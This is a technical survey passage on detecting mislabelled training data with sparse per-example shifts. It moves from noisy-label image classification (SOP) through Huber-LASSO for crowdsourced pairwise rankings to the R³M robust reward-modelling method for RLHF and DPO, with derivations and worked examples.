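In the first simulation, with random flips and 50 features, the shifts gained less than two points over the standard model, while both rivals gained between six and eight. The random flips match the flipping model's assumptions exactly, so it could describe the errors with two probabilities, whereas the shifts had to account for each error separately. The ranking changed when Tibshirani flipped all the negatives in one region of a single feature. The filter didn't help there because the neighbours of a wrong label were also wrong. Filters that learn from noisy labels can suffer from the same masking and swamping that affect outlier detection in regression.

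On the Wikipedia data, the filter reached an F1 of 83.04, close to the score with shifts. It discarded an occurrence of "Wilson" wrongly labelled as not a name, because other occurrences had the correct label. It also discarded "Cosmic Microwave", which was unusual but correctly labelled. These comparisons make shifts a reasonable choice when the kind of error is unknown, but a poor one when the errors are clearly uniform flips.

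### When the model can memorise the wrong labels

The text models had more features than examples and could have fitted almost any labels if a squared penalty had not kept their weights small. A large neural network, however, usually fits every label, including the wrong ones, when trained for long enough on noisy data.

The shifts are useless once the network fits the wrong labels, because the loss gradient for each mislabelled example is then close to zero and its shift stays at zero. Fitting every label with all shifts at zero gives zero loss and zero penalty, so no solution that flags an example can do better. Huber's loss also fails, because any loss that is smallest when predictions match labels is minimised by memorising the labels.

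Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this memorisation in 89 training runs of small networks on images of handwritten digits. As training continued, the networks' predictions for training images came to depend on which wrong labels those images had received. On held-out images with newly drawn wrong labels, this dependence stayed near zero. The networks had therefore learned individual errors, which do not carry over to new images.

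One approach keeps the outlier model linear. *Scalable Penalized Regression for Noise Detection in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) fits a linear regression from a partly trained network's features to the labels, with one sparse shift per example. It then removes the examples with nonzero shifts from training. *Knockoffs-SPR* (2023) also controls how many wrong labels remain among the examples judged clean, by comparing against artificially permuted labels.

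### Sparse over-parameterisation

In *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) still trained the shifts with the network but dropped the explicit penalty. Their method, sparse over-parameterisation (SOP), relies on networks' tendency to learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, the network's predictions still differ from many wrong labels, and the shifts can account for the difference before the network memorises those labels.

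With several classes, a shift needs one entry per class. For a picture of a dog labelled "cat", the label is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, so the ideal shift is +1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues write the shift sᵢ of example i as a difference of products,

sᵢ = uᵢ ⊙ uᵢ − vᵢ ⊙ vᵢ,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. They start u and v at almost zero and train them by gradient descent along with the network.

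The squares change how a shift grows. Under a squared loss, the gradient for an entry of u is proportional to u itself, so u grows exponentially, and from a tiny start it stays tiny for a long time. In the idealised case of infinitely small training steps,

u = u₀ exp(2αν).

Here u₀ is the starting value, α is the ratio of the shifts' learning rate to the network's, and ν is the gap between label and prediction, added up over training. With u₀ = e⁻⁸, a value from the paper's simulations, u reaches 1 when αν is 4, and the shift is then large enough to cancel a wrong label. At αν = 2, the shift is only 0.0003. A wrong label accumulates a large enough gap to be cancelled if the network's predictions keep differing from it, while a correct label that the network fits early does not.

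For linear models, Liu and colleagues prove that this behaviour amounts to an ℓ1 penalty. They write the predictions as Jθ, where J is a fixed table with one row per example. As the starting values shrink towards zero, with α adjusted to match, training arrives at the solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|, subject to Jθ + s = y,

with λ = −log(u₀) / (2α). For u₀ = e⁻⁸ this is 4/α, so faster shifts mean a lower price. This λ weighs the shifts against the size of the weights, not against the loss, and its values are not comparable with Tibshirani's. The effect is similar, however. In the formulas for the training path, each example moves the weights in proportion to its accumulated gap ν, and in the limit that gap cannot exceed λ. SOP thus caps an example's total influence over training, much as Huber's loss caps its pull at the end.

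### What the proof requires

Liu and colleagues show that the ℓ1 problem recovers the true weights and shifts exactly, for large enough λ, if

k²r < N / (4μ).

Here k is the number of wrong labels, N is the number of examples, r is the rank of J (how many independent directions its rows span), and μ is the coherence of J, which is at least 1. The coherence is N/r times the largest leverage, the measure of extreme inputs from the regression section. The condition therefore requires k² times the largest leverage to be below one quarter, so extreme examples are a danger here too, as they were in regression.

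The requirement allows very few wrong labels. With 50,000 examples, a rank of 10 and the lowest possible coherence, k² must be below 1,250, so at most 35 labels, or 0.07%, can be wrong. The experiments in the same paper had wrong-label rates of 20% to 80%.

The linear model also leaves out the problem that SOP is supposed to solve, which is that a deep network can overfit wrong labels. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that their model cannot do this because they assume J has low rank. The proof explains why the product form favours sparse shifts, but it does not establish that the shifts would account for the wrong labels before a network capable of memorising them did.

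Later theory has refined the first part. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) finds that products of more factors come closer to the ℓ1 solution for a given starting scale, and that convergence is slower on noisy data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that products favour sparsity without an explicit penalty only in specific settings, such as linear models, and that adaptive learning rates change training's implicit penalty. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam enlarge steps for parameters with small gradients, which counteracts the slow start that keeps SOP's shifts near zero. Xu and colleagues did not test SOP, but their analysis gives a reason to doubt that it would behave the same way under an optimiser other than the stochastic gradient descent with momentum that Liu and colleagues used.

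### Results, and how they have aged

Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. They replaced a share of the training labels with other classes chosen at random and measured accuracy on test images with clean labels.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, SOP | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.32% | 93.18% | 51.43% | 74.67% |
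| 40% | 82.65% | 90.09% | 45.23% | 70.12% |
| 60% | 76.15% | 86.76% | 36.31% | 60.26% |
| 80% | 59.28% | 68.32% | 20.23% | 30.20% |

In a related run on CIFAR-10, training accuracy on the noisy labels levelled off near 80% with 20% of labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped. This is the expected result if the network learned the correct labels and the shifts accounted for the flipped ones. SOP took 1.0 hours to train, compared with 0.9 for the standard method and 5.4 for DivideMix, which trains two networks.

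A sparse method can work when 60% of the labels are wrong because a wrong label changes only two entries of its shift. With 60% wrong labels, 12% of the entries are non-zero for 10 classes and 1.2% for 100 classes. A preference pair has a single shift, so 60% wrong labels would mean 60% non-zero shifts. With 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, SOP was less accurate than an earlier method, ELR, which reached 73.86%.

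The advantage was smaller on real errors. On a million clothing pictures from shopping sites, about 38.5% of them mislabelled, SOP reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for standard training and 73.2% for the best competitor in the paper. It scored 76.6% on mini WebVision, a set of web images. Four years later, *XMix* (2026) lists several methods between 80% and 82% on that benchmark.

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares methods on CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators. SOP+, a version of SOP with two extra training terms, reaches 67.81% accuracy, the same figure as in the 2022 paper. DivideMix, which SOP+ had beaten on randomly flipped labels, reaches 71.13%, and the 2025 paper's own method reaches 72.33%. SOP is no longer among the most accurate methods, but it may still be useful as a component. *When does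 Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) combined it with a method that uses information available only during training, and the combination beat either one alone on every dataset.

Recent work also questions the timing SOP depends on. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024), a follow-up, describes the method as using the reliable early network to learn the shifts. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, as did a small network trained on handwritten digits. These experiments used the whole dataset for every training step, whereas SOP normally trains on small batches, so they don't directly refute it. Still, on the arithmetic tasks the wrong labels' head start was larger when there were fewer of them, which is the situation a sparse model assumes.

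Memorisation is not always harmful. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs, some of them randomly labelled. Some of the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels, so preventing memorisation would have helped them little.

Plausible errors are a greater threat. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generated wrong labels that were plausible for a degraded version of the image. Networks fitted these labels as easily as correct ones, and DivideMix, which separates wrong labels from correct ones by their losses, failed at high noise levels. The benchmark did not cover SOP, but a shift can grow only while the network's prediction differs from the label, so it would grow little if the prediction were close to the wrong label from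 the start.

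## Crowdsourced rankings with unreliable comparisons

A classifier can test a suspicious label only against examples with similar features. Comparisons can also be checked for contradictions with one another. If the labels put A above B, B above C and C above A, no ranking agrees with all three.

Researchers who measure how good videos and images look to viewers had a practical use for this check because they had started to replace laboratory tests with cheaper online ones, where impatient participants sometimes answered at random. An existing method counted the circular triangles in each participant's answers, but it worked only if the participants had compared every pair. *Robust Evaluation for Quality of Experience in Crowdsourcing* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2013) used sparse shifts to handle incomplete data, and is one of the earliest applications of such shifts to preferences.

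### A score for each item and a shift for each comparison

The model for a comparison of items i and j is

Y = s(i) − s(j) + δ + ε.

Y is 1 if the annotator prefers i and −1 if the annotator prefers j, s(i) is the quality score of item i, and ε is noise. The shift δ (γ or E in the papers) is zero for most comparisons. This is again the regression with one shift per observation and an ℓ1 penalty on the shifts. Each row of inputs has a 1 for item i, a −1 for item j and zeros elsewhere. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores are set to add up to zero. The method gives the same scores as minimizing Huber's loss, and Xu and colleagues call it Huber-LASSO because LASSO is the usual name for least squares with an ℓ1 penalty.

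Squared loss can leave a large residual even when a yes-or-no label is correct. If two scores differ by 3, for example, a label of 1 leaves a residual of −2. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Statistical Ranking* that with λ = 1, every label that contradicts the scores gets a shift, while a label that agrees with them gets one only if the scores differ by more than 2. They consider this reasonable. The Bradley–Terry loss would not flag a label that agrees with the scores by a wide margin, because its gradient approaches zero as the margin grows.

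### Why an error shows up only in a loop

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the annotators record A over B, B over C and, wrongly, C over A. Going round the loop in this direction, all three labels are 1 and add up to 3. But the score differences round any loop add up to zero:

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

No choice of scores fits all three comparisons. Least squares gives all three items the same score and leaves a residual of 1 on every comparison, so the residuals can't be used to tell the wrong label from the correct ones.

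The shifts do not help. With λ = 0.5, the best fit has shifts that add up to 1.5, and the objective value is the same however that total is divided among the three comparisons. Placing all 1.5 on C over A produces the correct ranking, placing it on A over B produces B, C, A, and placing it on B over C produces C, A, B. All three solutions have an objective value of 1.125, and so does a shift of 0.5 on each comparison.

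Adding an item D that truly belongs between A and C, with the correct labels A over D and D over C, creates a second loop that includes the wrong label. The labels in this loop also add up to 3. A single shift of 3 on C over A would make the labels in each loop add up to zero, whereas shifts on the correct comparisons would have to total 6. The least-squares residual of the wrong comparison is now twice that of the others, and for any λ below 1.5 the model flags only the wrong comparison.

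| Comparisons | Leverage of the wrong one | Its residual | Residual of each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triangle | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Two triangles sharing the wrong comparison | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Wrong comparison on no loop | 1 | 0 | depends on the other loops |

The last row applies to an item F that appears in only one comparison, say with C. Whatever the label is, F's score can move to fit it perfectly, so the residual is always zero. No value of λ will flag this comparison, and no statistical method could check it from the labels alone.

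Two votes on the same pair also form a loop. If they disagree, we can't tell from them alone which is wrong, but a third vote breaks the tie. Majority voting therefore uses only these two-vote loops, while the shift model also uses longer ones.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) supplied the general mathematics in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, which splits any set of comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. In a connected network with n items and m comparisons, the cyclic part has m − n + 1 dimensions, one for each independent loop. The matrix I − H from the regression section extracts this part, and Huber-LASSO searches for a few shifts that account for most of it.

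Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles can come from sincere judgments as well as errors. In the Condorcet paradox, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, although every voter has a consistent ranking. A single person who weighs several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. The shift model would treat some of these sincere judgments as corrupted.

### When the wrong comparisons can be found

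In the 2014 paper, Xu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, Huber-LASSO flags every wrong comparison and no correct ones with probability at least 1 − 2/m.

1. The wrong comparisons must be distinguishable from a change in the scores. For a comparison network, this means that the correct comparisons alone must still connect all the items. If annotators reverse every comparison that involves the best item, the labels consistently describe it as the worst, and there is no contradiction to find.
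2. The correct comparisons must not mimic the wrong ones. With a single wrong comparison, the error must change its own residual more than any other residual. The single triangle fails this condition because all three residuals change equally. The two triangles satisfy it by a ratio of two to one.
3. The true shifts must be large compared with the noise. A sufficient λ is 2σ√(log m)/η, where σ is the noise level and η, between 0 and 1, measures how comfortably the second condition holds. The shifts must be somewhat larger than this λ.

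These conditions are close to necessary. If the second fails, the probability of avoiding false flags is below one half. If the third fails, the probability of finding all the wrong comparisons with the correct signs is also below one half.

The second condition is easy to meet when researchers choose many pairs at random. The leverages in a connected network of n items add up to n − 1, so with 16 items and 1,000 comparisons the average is 1.5%. An error then stays almost entirely in its own residual. The first condition can still fail if the errors concentrate on one item, because choosing the pairs at random does not make the errors random.

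### Biased scores and slow computation

One of Huber-LASSO's two known faults is that a flagged comparison still affects the fit with strength λ. In the example with two triangles and λ = 1, it correctly flags C over A, but that comparison still pushes the scores of A and C together, to 0.5 and −0.5. The correct labels alone would give 1 and −1. The simplest remedy is to drop the flagged comparisons and refit the scores by least squares.

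The other fault is that choosing λ takes a lot of computation. Every comparison adds a parameter, and the usual approach solves the problem along a path of λ values. Ordinary cross-validation is unstable here, because a left-out comparison has a shift of its own and the remaining data contain no information about it. Xu and colleagues instead validate on random mixtures of all the comparisons, but this can fail when there are many small errors. In that case, they recommend looking at the order in which comparisons get a shift as λ falls and removing, for example, the first 5%.

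*Robust Statistical Ranking* also proposes linearised Bregman iterations, which address both faults in one run. The algorithm keeps a running total for each comparison, starting at zero, and repeats three steps.

1. Compute the residuals from the current scores and shifts, and add a small multiple of each to its running total.
2. Give a shift to every comparison whose total is above 1 or below −1. The shift is the excess multiplied by a large constant κ.
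3. Update the scores to fit the labels minus the shifts.

The two triangles show how this removes the bias when the steps are very small and κ is very large. The wrong comparison's total grows twice as fast as the others and reaches the threshold of 1 when they are at 0.5. Its shift then jumps to 3, all residuals become zero, and the other totals stay at 0.5. The scores of A and C are 1 and −1 without a second fit. On noisy data, the totals of correct comparisons would eventually cross the threshold too, so the algorithm has to stop early, and the elapsed time plays the role of 1/λ.

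The algorithm's steps require so little computation that it can handle large problems. In one test, it reconstructed an image of 29,322 pixels from 346,737 brightness differences between nearby pixels, 10% of which contained large errors. The mean squared error was 0.17%, compared with 1.66% for least squares. None of the LASSO software that Xu and colleagues used could handle this problem.

Least trimmed squares is faster still on small problems. It alternates between fitting the scores and dropping the K comparisons with the largest residuals, and converges to a local optimum. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) added a way to estimate K. The method counts the comparisons that contradict the current scores, starts by dropping 75% of that number, and raises the number dropped by 3% per round until it matches the count.

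They reported that this was up to 190 times as fast as LASSO. Three years later, in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017) found the adaptive method only about three to eight times as fast. For 100 runs with 1,000 comparisons, 10% of them wrong, LASSO's time had fallen from 674 to 20 seconds, while the adaptive method's had hardly changed, from 3.9 to 3.5 seconds. With K known in advance, trimming was up to about 90 times as fast as LASSO.

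The adaptive rule also changes what counts as an outlier, because it drops about as many comparisons as contradict the final ranking. For 16 versions of one video, it dropped 716 of 3,840 comparisons, or 19%. Many of these may have been ordinary disagreements about similar videos. Viewers split 17 to 15 on one pair, and the adaptive method dropped the 15 votes while the other methods dropped the 17. Dropping one side's votes does little harm to a ranking, but it discards the evidence that the two videos were nearly equal, which a reward model needs.

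### Tests on simulated and real comparisons

To test detection, Xu and colleagues ranked 16 items at random, drew random comparisons between them and reversed a share of the labels. They measured how well the order of flagging separated wrong comparisons from correct ones. Each Huber-LASSO result below is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong comparison gets its shift before a randomly chosen correct one.

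| Labels reversed | 1,000 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

The method still finds most of the wrong labels when they make up 40% of the data, which is hardly sparse, because each pair was compared many times. Sixteen items form only 120 pairs, so there were on average 8 comparisons per pair in the smaller datasets and 42 in the larger ones. The reversals were also random, so they tended to cancel and leave the fitted ranking roughly correct.

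Real data have no known true ranking, but Xu and colleagues checked one disputed pair. Among 23,097 comparisons from 186 online observers, seven people preferred image 10 to image 2 and four preferred image 2. Least squares and Huber-LASSO both ranked image 10 higher. Removing the 5% most suspicious comparisons and refitting put image 2 slightly ahead, with a score of 0.286 against 0.270. The linearised Bregman iterations also ranked image 2 higher. The researchers then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred image 2.

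This supports using indirect comparisons to overrule a small majority, though it is a single pair with a narrow gap in scores. It also shows that what counts as a wrong label can be unclear. Image 2 was blurred, while image 10 had blocky patches in the background. Xu and colleagues suggest that the original majority looked mainly at the foreground. If so, their votes reflected a different judgment of quality rather than a mistake.

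### Learning from features

A score for each item cannot rank new items, and it needs loops to detect errors. Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels*, replaced the separate scores with a weighted sum of image features, s(i) = βᵀφ(i), where φ(i) lists the features of image i. The model becomes

Y = βᵀ[φ(i) − φ(j)] + δ + ε.

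All comparisons now share the weights β, so they can contradict one another even when they have no images in common. For example, ten pairs might contain twenty different images, with brightness as the only feature and one image in each pair brighter by 1. Nine labels favour the brighter image and one favours the darker. Separate scores for each image would fit all ten labels perfectly, but least squares with the shared weight gives β = 0.8. The residuals are then 0.2 for the nine labels and 1.8 in size for the exception, so a shift can pick out the exception.

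With d features, the space available for detecting errors has m − d dimensions instead of m − n + 1. The gain is largest when there are many images and few comparisons of each. To keep d small, Fu and colleagues reduced their feature lists, for example from 932 features to 150 in a study of which images people find interesting.

The experiments measured this effect by predicting age from photographs of faces, because the true ages were known. The errors were modelled on 4,000 human judgments, in which mistakes were more common when the ages were close, and some tests also added random labels. With 300 images, 600 comparisons and 55 features, sharing the feature weights across images increased the space for detecting errors from 301 to about 545 dimensions. At an error rate of 10%, the methods with and without features both predicted nearly as well as a model trained on the true ages. At 25%,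 the method with features was clearly better, and with 2,000 comparisons it remained useful up to an error rate of 35%.

Fu and colleagues say that their global method can find an error that majority voting keeps, but in their example it would need evidence from other comparisons. The example has five images in the true order A, B, C, D, E, with three votes on each neighbouring pair and on A and E. The majority is right about the neighbours and wrong about A and E, by two votes to one each time, which creates a loop. These votes have the same symmetry as the single triangle, so any of the five majorities could be the wrong one. Other comparisons can break the tie through further loops or shared features.

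Features also introduce a new kind of mistake, in which the model flags a correct preference as an error because the features don't capture the reason for it. In one example, an annotator found a picture of a woman on a bench more interesting than one of a beach, and the reference ranking agreed, but the model flagged the label as wrong. Fu and colleagues suspect that the woman's odd expression or the camera in her hands made the picture interesting, and that the features could not describe such details.

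### One pair per prompt

Preference datasets for language models commonly contain one pair of responses per prompt. With m prompts there are 2m responses and m comparisons, and no response appears twice, so the network consists of m separate pieces without loops. If every response had its own score, the scores would fit all the labels exactly and no shift would be needed.

Wrong labels can be detected only because one reward model scores all the responses, so a label on one prompt can be checked against patterns learned from other prompts, as in the brightness example. A linear reward with 1,000 features, fitted to 50,000 pairs, would leave at least 49,000 dimensions for finding errors. A neural network with more parameters than pairs may leave none, because it may memorise the wrong labels, as happens in image classification.

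Which labels look wrong depends on how the model generalises across prompts. Suppose annotators usually prefer detailed answers, but on one medical question an expert prefers the shorter answer because the longer one recommends a dangerous dose. A model that has learned to favour detail but does not recognise that the dose is dangerous will flag the expert's label. Once a model has learned a bias towards length, labels that share it will look correct.

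Collecting the data differently would restore some of the missing checks. A second vote on the same pair can reveal a conflict, and a third can settle it. Separate judgments on all six pairs of four responses give three independent loops to check for consistency. Pairs derived from one annotator's ranking can't provide this check, because they are always consistent, even if the ranking is wrong.

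## The R³M model: a shift for every preference pair

R³M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF), which Bukharin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, takes preference data in their usual form, with one label per pair. It compares each label with the current reward model's prediction, so it does not need repeated votes or loops of comparisons.

R³M fits the shifted Bradley–Terry model, in which a label with margin m has probability σ(m + δ), by minimising

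Σᵢ [ −log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ| ]

over the network's weights and the shifts together. In robotics, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its individual steps, in which later steps may count for less.

When Bukharin and colleagues first state their objective, they average the losses over all n pairs but sum the penalties. Taken literally, this objective allows no shifts unless λ is below 1/n. Their algorithm, however, weighs the penalty against the loss of a single pair, as in the formula above, and the λ values in their experiments, between 0.1 and 0.9, only make sense on that scale.

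### Solving for the shift

Suppose the network is fixed for the moment, so that m is just a number. For a positive shift, the derivative of the pair's cost with respect to δ is

−(1 − σ(m + δ)) + λ.

The first part is the pull that remains after the shift, and λ is the price of shifting a little further. The cost is lowest where the two cancel, which happens when σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ. Inverting the sigmoid gives m + δ = log(1/λ − 1), where log is the natural logarithm, so

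δ = log(1/λ − 1) − m.

This is positive only if m lies below the threshold log(1/λ − 1). At or above the threshold, the pull is no greater than λ even without a shift, so a positive shift would cost more than it saves. A negative shift never pays, because it makes the recorded label less probable and adds to the penalty as well. The best shift is therefore

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 ).

With λ = 0.75, for example, the threshold is −1.10. A pair at m = −3 gets a shift of 1.90, which raises the probability of its label from 0.05 to 0.25. A pair at m = −8 gets a shift of 6.90 and also ends up at 0.25. All flagged pairs end up with the same label probability, 1 − λ, however strongly their labels contradicted the model. If λ were 1 or more, no pair would get a shift, because the pull is always below 1.

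The formula is older than R³M. Lee, MacEachern and Jung (2012), in *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency*, derived it for ordinary logistic regression with one shift per example.

### One training step

Bukharin and colleagues train the reward network by repeating three steps.

1. Take a pair, compute both rewards with the current network, and subtract them to get m.
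2. Compute the shift from the formula.
3. Hold the shift fixed and take one gradient step on the network's weights to reduce −log σ(m + δ).

In practice, the program does this for a small batch of pairs at a time. Lee and colleagues used a similar alternation, but they refitted the whole model each time the shifts changed. Their procedure converges to the single best solution if the objective is strictly convex. With a neural network, a full refit every round would take far too long and would lack that guarantee, so taking one gradient step is more sensible.

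Ordinary reward training already includes the first and third steps, apart from the shift. The second step adds a subtraction and a comparison for each pair, since log(1/λ − 1) is a constant, whereas computing a single reward with a seven-billion-parameter language model takes billions of operations. R³M also doesn't need memory to store the shifts, because each shift depends only on the pair's current margin and the program can recompute it whenever the pair comes up. Sparse over-parameterisation, the image-classification method, has to store and train its shifts.

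Bukharin and colleagues call the extra computation "negligible", which is clearly right for a single training run. Choosing λ takes more computation because each value tried needs its own training run. They tried nine values for the robot tasks and three for each language task.

### The version for direct preference optimisation

R³M-DPO adds the shift to DPO's margin, which comes from log-probability ratios instead of a reward model. It minimises

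Σᵢ [ −log σ( β log [π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − β log [π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)] + δᵢ ) + λ|δᵢ| ]

over the policy π and the shifts. The formula for the best shift stays the same, and DPO computes the margin anyway.

DPO training starts from the reference model, so every log ratio and every margin is initially zero. For language models, Bukharin and colleagues considered only values of λ between 0.65 and 0.85, all of which put the threshold below zero. No pair therefore gets a shift in the first training step, which is identical to that of plain DPO. R³M-DPO can flag a pair only after training on other pairs has pushed its margin below the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues went through the data only once, so each pair's shift affected training only when that pair came up, and a flipped label in the first batch had its full effect.

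The threshold also depends on β, because β converts log ratios into margins. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.1, a margin of −1.10 corresponds to a difference of −11 between the two log ratios. A pair therefore gets a shift only if the policy has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 59,000 against the label. Small changes in token probabilities can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, making each token in a 200-token preferred response about 5% less probable is enough. Halving β doubles the required change in the log ratios, so a value of λ that works well with one β may flag far fewer pairs with a smaller one.

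### A logistic loss with a capped pull

Bukharin and colleagues present the shifts as estimates of the annotators' errors. But as in linear regression, we can also eliminate the shifts and derive the loss that remains. Their paper does not include this derivation, which takes only a few lines.

Write t for the threshold log(1/λ − 1). If m ≥ t, the shift is zero and the pair costs −log σ(m), as usual. If m < t, the shift is t − m. The shifted margin is then t, so the first term of the cost is −log σ(t) = −log(1 − λ), and the penalty is λ(t − m). The total is

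−log(1 − λ) + λ(t − m).

Below the threshold, then, the loss is a straight line that rises by λ for every unit the margin falls. The line and the curve have the same value and the same slope at t, so they join smoothly. Since the pull is the size of the slope,

pull = min( σ(−m), λ ).

R³M is therefore the ordinary logistic loss with the pull of each pair capped at λ, just as Huber's loss is squared error with a capped pull. The alternating algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on this capped loss, because the third step holds the best shift fixed, which gives a flagged pair a pull of exactly λ. A programmer could implement R³M by changing the loss function, without computing any shifts.

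Lee and colleagues had found the same straight line for logistic regression. They also proved a general version for any convex loss that decreases smoothly as the margin grows. The general version does not cover the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a common type of classifier. The hinge loss is already a straight line at low margins, and they note that ℓ1-penalised shifts have no useful effect on it.

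They warn against confusing the capped loss with a truncated one. Flagged pairs still matter under the capped loss because their penalty keeps growing as the margin falls. They can seem not to matter because, after the shift, the first term of the cost is the same for all of them. This confusion could easily cause a programming error. If the software treats the shift as a function of the network's weights and the programmer leaves out the penalty, thinking it irrelevant to the network, the gradient of every flagged pair is zero and these pairs drop out of training. The result is a different method, with a loss that is no longer convex in the margin. Either holding the shift constant or including the penalty avoids the error.

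R³M is less powerful than the comparison with Huber's loss can make it sound. Unlike a case's pull in regression, a preference pair's pull is below 1 even without a cap, so a cap of 0.85 removes at most 15% of it, and a cap of 0.65 at most 35%.

### What a non-zero shift means

R³M flags a pair if the rewards alone give its label a probability below 1 − λ, and the shift then raises that probability to 1 − λ.

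| λ | Threshold, log(1/λ − 1) | Flagged if the label's probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 0.85 | −1.73 | 15% |

At λ = 0.5, the flagged pairs are exactly those on which the model and the label disagree. Below 0.5, they also include pairs on which the two agree. At λ = 0.1, a pair with m = 1 gets a shift of 1.20, even though the model gives its label a probability of 73%. Early in training, when all margins are near zero, a λ this low flags almost every pair.

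Bukharin and colleagues often chose a low λ in the robot experiments. It was below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 combinations of task and noise they list, including seven where it was 0.1. In those seven, the shifts were sparse only if the model came to assign a probability of at least 90% to most of the labels, so it is doubtful that the method was picking out a few outliers.

A flag can be misleading with a higher λ too. Suppose the data is uncorrupted, the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward model is perfect. If two options differ by 2 in reward, 12% of the labels will still favour the worse one. Those labels have a margin of −2, so R³M with λ = 0.75 flags all of them, even though they are ordinary errors that the standard loss already allows for. We therefore can't use the share of flagged pairs to estimate the share of corrupted ones.

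In other cases, the reward model is wrong about a correctly labeled pair. Bukharin and colleagues discuss rewards that change abruptly in some situations, which are hard for a neural network to fit. They suggest that R³M can treat pairs from such situations as outliers, which doesn't improve the reward there but lets the network fit the rest better. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the abrupt changes are. A household robot's reward may drop most sharply when the robot breaks something, and its developers would be especially reluctant to reduce the influence of correct labels about breakages.

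### Near-ties and the size of rewards

A λ below one half also exaggerates narrow majorities. Suppose many annotators label the same pair and 51% of them prefer A to B. The standard loss gives a reward difference of 0.04, which reproduces the 51%. With λ = 0.1, every label pulls with strength 0.1 while the difference is below 2.20. The 51% therefore outweigh the 49% up to 2.20, and the two sides balance at 2.24, where the model predicts that 90% of annotators prefer A.

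With λ = 0.75, the fitted difference is 0.04, the correct value, because no label reaches the cap. The fit is distorted only when the majority exceeds 75%, and the distortion is mild. For a true preference of 90%, the fitted difference is 2.4 instead of 2.2.

Lee and colleagues point out that their linearised losses are consistent for classification, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for each pair agrees with the majority. This also holds for λ = 0.1, but consistency concerns only which option is preferred. A policy trained on the rewards also depends on the size of the reward differences, since it may have to give up a little reward in one situation to gain more in another. If near-ties and clear preferences both produce large differences, the policy can make that trade-off badly.

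### A flipped pair beside an honest one

For example, a batch might contain two pairs. The first has a flipped label, but the model has learned the correct ranking, so the pair's margin is −3. The second has a correct label, but the model still scores both options equally, so the margin is 0.

| Loss | Pull of the flipped pair | Pull of the honest pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
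| R³M, λ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| R³M, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The ratio between the pulls matters more than their individual sizes. Shrinking all pulls by the same factor has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser that Bukharin and colleagues used for the robots' reward models, largely cancels even this effect because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

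With λ = 0.75, the flipped pair still pulls 1.5 times as hard as the honest one. Lowering λ to 0.5 brings the ratio for these two pairs down to 1, and further reductions leave it there. A lower λ does still help honest pairs that the model has already learned. An honest pair at m = 3 has a pull of 0.05, so the flipped pair pulls 20 times as hard under the standard loss, 16 times as hard with λ = 0.75 and twice as hard with λ = 0.1. The choice of λ therefore has to balance protecting well-learned pairs against distorting near-ties.

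No value of λ can bring the ratio below 1, because the capped pull never shrinks as the margin falls. The label that most contradicts the model therefore always has at least as much pull as any other.

### What the cap leaves in place

R³M never discards a wrong label, so the label still limits how far the margin can grow. In the earlier example, 21 annotators compare the same two responses and one of them labels the pair wrongly. The margin of the 20 correct labels stops growing at 3.0 under the standard loss, at 3.2 under R³M with λ = 0.75, and at 5.3 with λ = 0.1.

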